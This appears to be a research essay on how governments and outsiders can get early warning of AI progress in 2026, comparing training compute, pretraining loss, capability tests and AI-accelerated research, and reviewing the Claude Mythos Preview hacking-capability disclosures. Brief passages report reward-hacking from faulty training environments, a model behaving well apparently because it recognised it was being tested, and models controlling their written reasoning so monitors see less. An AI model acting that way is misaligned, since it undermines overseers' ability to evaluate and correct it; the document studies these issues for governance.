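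Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that the older relation between training scale and capability has not fully returned. On 4 December its cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for their main duties. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

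In the opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If they did, a compute threshold would still catch the most capable models, at least for now, but miss the smaller ones that come close to them in capability.

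Training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do because developers have found so many other ways to improve models, including better pretraining for the same compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) was therefore right to warn that many governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable models. Caputo's reason was that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but it wasn't. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before.

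### Same loss, different model

If compute is a poor guide, a company could instead publish its pretraining loss, which reflects better data and methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs, and the figures can be used to check how closely loss correlates with capability. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 and Faisal report them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
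|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. The best score on the public index rose by about 11 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. On that rough comparison, reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible were equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the frontier. The scores seem reliable enough for this purpose, as Epoch AI scored o3 at 147 and Anthropic scored it at 149.

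Part of o3's advantage over GPT-4o comes from the computing it uses to answer a question, which isn't reflected in its pretraining loss or training compute. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss. An outsider who knew everything about the pretraining of GPT-4o and o3 would have thought they were nearly the same model.

The longer record is similar. thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining. The small differences in loss may not be reliable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period and used a fairly small sample of text for the test. But no plausible correction would change the trend enough for it to have predicted o3's abilities.

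### What Kaplan thinks loss is good for

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was replying to Pachocki's proposal that companies set common limits partly in terms of loss, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

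Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss are relevant to warning time. Loss sums up a wide range of abilities in a single number, and models don't reach the maximum score on it, whereas they do on ordinary tests. A fall in loss may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. The developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which could be months before release.

Kaplan accepts much of this but thinks loss usually sets a minimum for a model's capability, not a maximum. A model with a much lower loss than its predecessors will probably be at least as good as they were, and reinforcement learning may make it much better. A reliable minimum would be useful to a government that wants a warning because it would produce few false alarms, although it would miss models like o3. However, even the minimum is hard to put into familiar terms. According to 机器之心, METR found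 that OpenAI's capability scores had not sped up nearly as much in 2026 as its loss had.

Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing limits on loss, one of which is the effect of reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

A company could also easily make its loss look worse without making the finished model any worse. It could change how fast the model learns at the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or test the model on text in a slightly unfamiliar format. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't choose a model for its low loss. But the company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results, which an auditor would be more likely to detect.

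Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can turn a small flaw into a habit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

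To support this, Kaplan compares four models that went through the later stages of training together. On an automated audit of misbehaviour, where lower is better, the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79, and the largest, Fable 5.2, 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company can't settle the question. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

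A serious counterargument is that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan admits that OpenAI has seen this, and that a recent Claude model was better than earlier ones at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan responds that the models used as monitors will improve as well.

Only the objection about reinforcement learning applies fully when loss is used as a warning. A company that only has to report its loss has little reason to distort the figure and no reason to switch to another kind of training. If a government attaches consequences to the report, such as an inspection whenever the loss falls below a certain level, the figure works like a mild limit and companies have a mild reason to game it.

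Kaplan would keep loss as an early indicator and add three measures: the finished model's score on a capability index, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would check the figures, including those for models the public can't use.

### How early each sign comes and how much it tells

Of these measures, the speed-up of AI research is the newest warning sign and the most relevant to the feedback loop that Stix and colleagues describe. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its engineers were each adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing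 about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks this estimate is also somewhat too high.

A fixed task gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But the task has a clear goal and an automatic check, and Anthropic says Claude is still much weaker at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

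It's unclear how much these gains have sped up progress in the models themselves. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at the capability index company by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same reinforcement learning gain OpenAI had seen a year earlier, and not, as many people believe, from AI coding agents writing a high share of its code.

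Capability tests are the most direct sign of what a model can do, but they are becoming less precise. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The table lists the four signs from the earliest to the latest.

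| Sign | When a developer could first report it | What outsiders would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | At any time, even before it plans the next run | Whether progress may be about to speed up | Nothing about particular abilities, and an uncertain link to progress |
| Training compute | Before the run, as a plan | That a large model may be coming | Can point the wrong way, as with GPT-5 |
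| Pretraining loss | As a forecast early in the run; as a measurement by the end of pretraining | A rough minimum for general capability | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | On rough versions during training; properly after reinforcement learning | What the model can do | Latest to arrive, and the best models outgrow the tests |

Ranking the measures by how informative they are almost reverses the order. Capability tests come first by a wide margin, because they are the only measure a school or a bank could act on without a specialist to interpret it. Loss comes second, because it can be compared across a company's models and a sharp fall is a good reason to expect a stronger model. Measures of AI-assisted research come third, though they could become the most important of the four if AI takes over most of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the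 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish such measures, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing between uses.

For an official assessing models made since late 2024, the compute used in a single training run is less informative than the company's total research compute, and a few test results would be more informative than either. Single-run compute would have been a fair warning sign between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when each generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before and pretraining accounted for nearly all of it. A company could test a model before it is finished, first when pretraining ends and then every few weeks during reinforcement learning. With o3, the later tests would have shown the gain that its loss did not.

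## What outsiders knew before developers published their figures

Employees who test a model during training know things about it that nobody else does. Outsiders can look for clues by testing the models already on sale, following the construction of data centres and listening to what a company's staff say. If they can work out most of what matters, secrecy shortens society's warning time only slightly.

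On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released its pretraining losses. The figures go back to GPT-3.5, so one can compare them with what outsiders believed in the months before the release. Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December.

### The break in OpenAI's losses

Cotra and Denain plotted the 13 models' losses on OpenAI's own code against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

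Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. That put OpenAI's pretraining about four and a half years ahead of trend by November. This estimate is fragile because it comes from dividing by a very small slope. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speed-up at fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. Cotra and Denain left the last point on OpenAI's chart out of their fit because it belongs to an internal model that the public can't use.

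Some readers, including Toby Ord according to thezvi, wondered whether the bend in the chart might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's change in how it splits text into tokens can't explain the bend, because that change came with GPT-4o in 2024 and the bend is in 2026.

Recent models may also train on more code, which would make them better at predicting code in particular. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked this by measuring the losses of 19 downloadable models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. The three losses rose and fell together, and Ivanov's results hardly depended on which kind of text he used. This makes the suspicion less plausible, but OpenAI's sample is small and comes from one company's files. If OpenAI's models wrote some of that code, later OpenAI models might also predict it more easily.

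More puzzlingly, METR found no matching break in two measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers published on 5 December, in a note that had less review than METR's full reports. Models differ in how well they use a longer answer, and gains in that skill raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes. On this account, OpenAI's progress came mostly from longer reasoning until 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, while the overall pace stayed about the same.

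If that is right, OpenAI's silence hid a change in why its models were improving much more than a change in how good they were. Someone who followed the public scores would have had a fair idea of what the released models could do. They would have known less about what might come next, because a company that finds new gains in pretraining can still add reinforcement learning on top. The scores may also have missed a speed-up, since the best models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure well.

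Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll's account of METR's analysis, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's losses were already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

### The nine-month delay

About nine months passed between the break in February and OpenAI's publication in November. Only part of that time counts as lost warning time, because OpenAI couldn't have announced a new trend in the week it began.

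GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, but that dip did not last. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to thezvi, but GPT-5.5 scored only about as well as GPT-4.5. A cautious analyst at OpenAI could have taken this for another temporary improvement rather than a trend.

A rough calculation shows how long the doubt might have lasted. The new rate is 0.134 a year faster than the old one, so a model released t years after the break should have a loss about 0.134 × t below the old trend. Suppose that a single model can stray from the trend by 0.028, as GPT-4.5 did. The gap reaches that size, and then twice that size, when

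0.134 × t = 0.028, so t ≈ 0.21 years, or 2.5 months

0.134 × t = 0.056, so t ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Measured from mid-February, the gap would have matched the earlier blip by the start of May and been twice as large by mid-July. If OpenAI had published the figures then, the public would have had them about four months sooner.

OpenAI could probably have been confident earlier than that, because the calculation uses release dates, which often come months after the company has measured the loss. Its researchers also knew what they were planning, and people who have tested a better method on small models and booked the chips for a larger run have good reason to expect a lower loss before measuring it. OpenAI could have published a forecast in the spring, though like any forecast it might have been wrong.

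On 8 September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians therefore learned what the new models could do almost eleven weeks before they saw the loss curve in November.

The release gave some advance notice. It included a point for the internal model, whose loss was lower than that of any released model. Overfeed.news reports that it also included a forecast by Pachocki that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027. According to Faisal, the lowest point on Anthropic's curve is also for a system in internal use.

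Pachocki's main aim was to create a common measure for shared safety standards, not to warn the public, and he accepted that this would help competitors. That aim may explain the timing. Figures meant for an agreement between companies are most useful when the companies are discussing one, which may not be when a trend first becomes clear.

OpenAI's rivals showed no clear sign of hurrying in response. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their losses too, and on 4 December Kaplan did so for Anthropic, "responding in kind" to Pachocki. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI that improves itself. This is only weak evidence against the claim that disclosure speeds up a race, because two weeks is a short time and a company that decided to hurry might not say so.

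### Whether public remarks already explained the break

On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the jump in METR's chart mostly fits what people already knew. The explanation has three steps:

1. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, which gw calls common knowledge and supports with a link to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis.
2. Around March 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
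3. OpenAI then had more computing power than its earlier runs had used, and could apply it in a few larger runs, some of which may have overlapped.

The dates fit. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That would put five to six months between the model and Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three to four months, so there would have been time for another run. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

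Anthropic's curve supports gw's reading that OpenAI's loss fell so fast because the company was catching up after two bad years. Anthropic had no such slump, and its curve shows a milder break, as we would expect if gw is right. The capability scores also fit, since they show no sudden acceleration at OpenAI.

But gw put the pieces together after METR had drawn the chart, and explaining an event afterward is much easier than warning of it beforehand. In March, an outsider could have concluded from Brockman's remark that a strong model was coming, but executives often talk that way about their next product, and the remark as gw describes it didn't indicate how fast the loss would fall.

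Outsiders had also drawn opposite conclusions from the public evidence. In 2025, Caputo suggested that pretraining might be hitting a wall, while Raschka repeatedly said it wasn't. Raschka was right, and welcomed OpenAI's figures as the first supporting information from one of the secretive companies. The release gave people who already held the correct view evidence they could show to others. A civil servant who had to choose between two experts would have found that evidence useful months earlier.

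The public evidence also isn't enough to determine why the loss fell. If OpenAI was catching up, the fast rate should end once it has used its spare chips and its stock of ideas. If AI was speeding up the research, the rate could continue or rise. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the two explanations. A lower loss from a run ten times as large would point to catching up on scale. A lower loss from a run of the same size would mean that OpenAI had found better methods, though the chart would not show whether people or AI had found them.

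Training compute is a poor warning on its own, but here it would make another published figure much more informative.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Outsiders can see the quality of a company's models more easily than the speed of its AI research. In the autumn of 2026, METR got unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

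METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the public saw the conclusion. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

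Two informed readers reacted very differently to the result. Mowshowitz wrote that it "seems like what has been obviously happening", and that it matched both the companies' statements and the visible trend. Tom Davidson, who studies the feedback loop between AI and AI research at the research organisation Forethought, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised or expected. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner and considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely.

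Davidson follows AI closely, so the gaps in his knowledge are better evidence of how much secrecy hides than gaps in the public's knowledge would be. The redactions also left him unsure about the points that matter most for his forecast. For example, METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the following 12 months, but Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. METR also thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but the details of those factors are missing too.

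Outsiders had noticed parts of this earlier. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, without internal models or private scores. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for acceleration across the industry. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, used each to predict later ones, and repeated this as it added more data. Progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best description was one trend for non-reasoning models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models.

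Even with public data, Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate, because several other accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. Some delay in recognising a trend comes from the small number of models, and would remain even if every company disclosed everything.

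Outsiders were worse at identifying causes. In the spring of 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay on Benjamin Todd's Substack, concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. METR's assessment half a year later suggested otherwise. However, its range of estimates is wide, and nostalgebraist still suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from reinforcement learning.

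A closer estimate came from a single number that Anthropic had published, the eightfold rise in the code its staff merged each day. In July, according to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implied that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A simple formula illustrates how such an inference can work:

research output = codeˢ × other work¹⁻ˢ

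Here s is the weight of coding in research. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8ˢ, which is 2 if s is one third but only about 1.5 if s is one fifth. The result depends heavily on this weight, which outsiders have to guess. A researcher's productivity is also not the same thing as the speed of the company's progress. Still, Kwa's estimate came four months before METR's assessment. Kwa could make it only because Anthropic had chosen to disclose the figure, so it is better evidence that outsiders can learn a lot from a small disclosure than that they can manage without one.

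Insiders don't know everything either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to put it together. If all of it had been published, outsiders would have had the same difficulty interpreting it, but many more people could have worked on it.

### Estimating training compute from outside

Outsiders have several sources besides what the companies publish.

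| Source | What it reveals | How early | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | The size of a data centre and its power supply | Often a year or more before the chips run | Who will use the site, and for what |
| Chip sales | How much computing power the industry is buying | Every quarter, after the sale | Sellers seldom reveal how many chips each customer got |
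| Prices and revenue | Demand for chips and for AI products | Mostly after release | Many possible causes |
| Leaks and staff remarks | Code names, dates and sometimes abilities | Weeks or months before release | Rumour and promotion |

Images and permits are the earliest of these and the hardest to hide, since a large data centre needs land, cooling equipment and a connection to the grid. But getting from a building to a training run takes several assumptions. Suppose images and permits show a site with 100 megawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site can run about 71,000 chips. At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40% of which the run actually achieves, 90 days of training come to

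71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The site may also serve customers or run experiments. If the company used only a quarter of the chips, achieved 30% of their peak speed and trained for 60 days, the total would be about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With all the chips, 50% of peak speed and 120 days, it would be about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even an outsider who knew the hardware exactly could only narrow the total to a thirteenfold range, which includes California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

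On 4 December, Anthropic revealed that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing needed to train Claude. He admitted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its competitors, but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy. He gave an upper limit and no exact figures, so outsiders can't calculate how far off their estimates were.

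Outsiders could see how capable Claude was but overestimated the computing used to train it, so they underestimated how much Anthropic could get out of each chip. They would then have expected smaller developers to need longer to build something similar. The overestimate may therefore have done harm, even though it made people expect a larger project than the real one.

backslashN sees a consequence for international agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish improvements in their methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less computing than people thought, smaller clusters without inspectors could become dangerous sooner. The imaginary 100-megawatt site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days, and a site a tenth of its size would reach 10²⁵ in the same time. Smaller buildings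 are also harder to recognise from above.

Satellite images would have done little to reveal the acceleration that METR studied. Davidson notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while its training compute did not grow any faster than before. Outsiders who tracked construction and chip deliveries would have seen a company growing at its usual pace.

Economic signs are less direct. The essay on Todd's Substack suggested that the price of computing should rise if methods improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, and that it might be rising. It added that AI revenue growth seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic. But chip shortages also raise prices, and a company can win customers from a rival without any change in the pace of research.

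Leaks and staff remarks are the only outside sources that can describe a model before its release, as the leak about Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026. Their reliability varies, and Brockman's comment on Spud turned out to be a good clue, but outsiders couldn't have checked it at the time. People also lose track of who said what. Mowshowitz's post on OpenAI's losses first said METR had confirmed that the release had a real cost for OpenAI. A corrected copy attributes this to one METR employee, who was speaking personally.

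Rival companies don't know much more than other outsiders. Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than other developers, IT之家 reports, but McCandlish said the company can't check this because it can't see their training data. If Anthropic has to guess how much compute its competitors use, publishing the figures would tell competitors something new. This weakens the argument that secrecy about compute is pointless because rivals already have good estimates.

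### Inattention as a rival explanation

Much of what outsiders could have known was openly available. Epoch AI publishes its scores, Brockman spoke in public, and people could try the released models. If most people did not follow any of this, more disclosure might have informed only specialists.

People who follow public sources closely can come to expect nearly what insiders expect. Mowshowitz had no access to Anthropic's internal evidence, yet he found METR's conclusion unsurprising. Davidson's surprise suggests that close attention isn't always enough, at least for judging the speed of research inside a company. A survey could test how much close attention helps by asking developers' staff, the general public, and people who follow AI closely but have never worked for a developer what they expect AI to do in the next few years. If the staff expected faster progress than the public, and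 the close followers agreed with the staff, inattention would explain most of the difference. If the close followers agreed with the public, the more likely cause would be private information or the kind of person who joins an AI company. Surveying new employees in their first week and again a year later would help distinguish these two causes.

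## What people did with early notice in two cases from 2026

Twice in 2026, people heard what an unreleased AI model could do before they could try it. In the spring, a leak and then a planned announcement revealed how good Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. In December, the US government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Both warnings were about what models could do, not how much compute had gone into them. They are therefore a fairly direct test of whether early notice leads people to prepare or to panic.

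### The leak of 26 March

Anthropic gave the first notice by accident when it left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The files included a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, that it was the company's most powerful yet, and that no other model came close to it at hacking. The company also expected a wave of similar models that would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

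After Fortune told Anthropic about the files, the company closed them to the public and blamed human error in the settings of its publishing software. It confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

Investors reacted first. Sharecast News (2026) reported that by the afternoon of 27 March, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had each fallen 5% to 6%, and shares in Tenable had fallen 8.3%. Analysts at the bank Berenberg called the broad sell-off harsh. Anthropic's existing security product helps programmers write safer code, a segment the analysts put at about 1.2% of the market, while companies like Palo Alto Networks protect the systems the code runs on. The analysts thought the news was worse for companies like Tenable, which help customers manage known flaws.

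Tenable fell the most, so investors were not selling indiscriminately. Berenberg expected only incremental gains from the new model, but later measurements showed that the gains were larger. On this point, Anthropic's draft was more accurate than the calm analysts' expectations.

The leak did little for defenders. They learned 12 days early that a strong hacking model existed, but they had neither the model nor a list of the flaws it had found. They could install overdue updates and wait. According to the draft, Anthropic intended to give selected organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software, but that help was not available when the news leaked.

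### The announcement of 7 April

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave roughly 40 to 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It said the model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

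Project Glasswing is close to what Delaney and Acharya had proposed, and it is an adaptation buffer in Toner's sense.

On the same day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Many were already in Washington for another meeting, so attending took little extra time.

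Other countries followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. In a speech on 15 April, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, named Mythos as a major concern, and British regulators arranged to brief a group that includes the heads of the eight largest UK banks. Anthropic planned to give British financial institutions access to the model the following week. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) describes policymakers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as having far more questions than answers.

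| | Leak of 26 March | Announcement of 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| What people learned | That a model with strong hacking skills existed | Examples of what it had found, and who would get access |
| What defenders received | Nothing | The model itself, for about 40 to 50 organisations |
| First visible response | Investors sold security shares | Partners looked for flaws and regulators briefed banks |

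The planned notice clearly led to more preparation than the leak did, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the leak came first, when the news was still a shock. By the time of the announcement, investors and officials had already had 12 days to get used to the idea. The announcement also caused plenty of alarm, as the IMF meetings showed.

Access mattered at least as much as timing. A bank that attended the Treasury meeting without access to Mythos knew it should worry but couldn't use the model to search its own systems for flaws. It would still benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixed a flaw in software it used.

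### How large the jump was

A hacker needs to be able to find a flaw in a program and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner would not allow. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a large advance in both abilities.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

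This jump was ahead of the trend, so it would have surprised people even if Anthropic had published everything it knew about earlier models. A bank that planned its defences by extending the trend would have expected exploits of this quality around November 2026, with an uncertainty interval from July 2026 to May 2027.

Epoch AI also explains why some people saw no jump. Several early comparisons used a mid-development version of Mythos Preview that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version partners received in April was much stronger. Some older tests were also so easy for both models that they could not show the difference. A company that reported only on its early version would have warned people about a considerably weaker model than the one partners received.

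Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported similar progress in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

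The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff defending it and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but that its performance against good defences was still unknown.

The test may also have understated some of the model's abilities. Results were still improving when the model reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process. In the institute's first report, the model failed a second simulation, set in an industrial plant, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems. Epoch AI notes that the April version later completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute has since described the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest since it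 began testing.

The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security company AISLE said even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used as examples.

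The software library curl is a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI tools to check it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch AI seems right that the advance in writing exploits was large, while the advance in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

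### Whether the alarm was premature

Six weeks after the announcement, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) described a gap between policymakers and people who work in security. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle for months, if not years. The hard part was checking the bugs, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, pointed out that most attacks still didn't use AI.

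The security writer Bruce Schneier called the episode a successful publicity exercise by Anthropic. Reuters also thought the response had raised the company's standing as well as the sense of threat. The warning about GPT-2 had also served as advertising.

Later data seem to support the sceptics. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls of American adults in June and September 2026 showed no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence has three limits. The first poll took place about two months after the announcement, so the comparison misses any earlier rise. An attack on a water company or a theft of government secrets might not show up in a survey of individuals. For most of this period, criminals could not easily get a model as good as Mythos Preview.

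On 11 May Google said it had caught a major cybercrime group that had used AI to find an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. Google called this the first such case. Mythos Preview was not on public sale, and Reuters does not link it to the case. The case is therefore better evidence for the general worry about AI and hacking than for the special alarm over Mythos Preview.

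We would expect few incidents after either a false alarm or a warning that worked. The table uses invented probabilities to compare four explanations, which we treat as equally likely at the start.

| Explanation | Chance of few incidents if it is true | Probability before the polls | Probability after the polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger was small | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| The danger was real, but defenders prepared in time | 90% | 25% | 30% |
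| The danger was real, but attackers did not have such a model yet | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| The danger was real, attackers had a model and defenders were not ready | 30% | 25% | 10% |

The polls make the worst explanation less likely, but we would need other evidence to tell the other three apart. If preparation worked, organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview should have suffered fewer break-ins than similar organisations without it, and attackers should have tried to use flaws that the partners had already fixed. If attackers were waiting for a good enough model, incidents should rise as such models spread.

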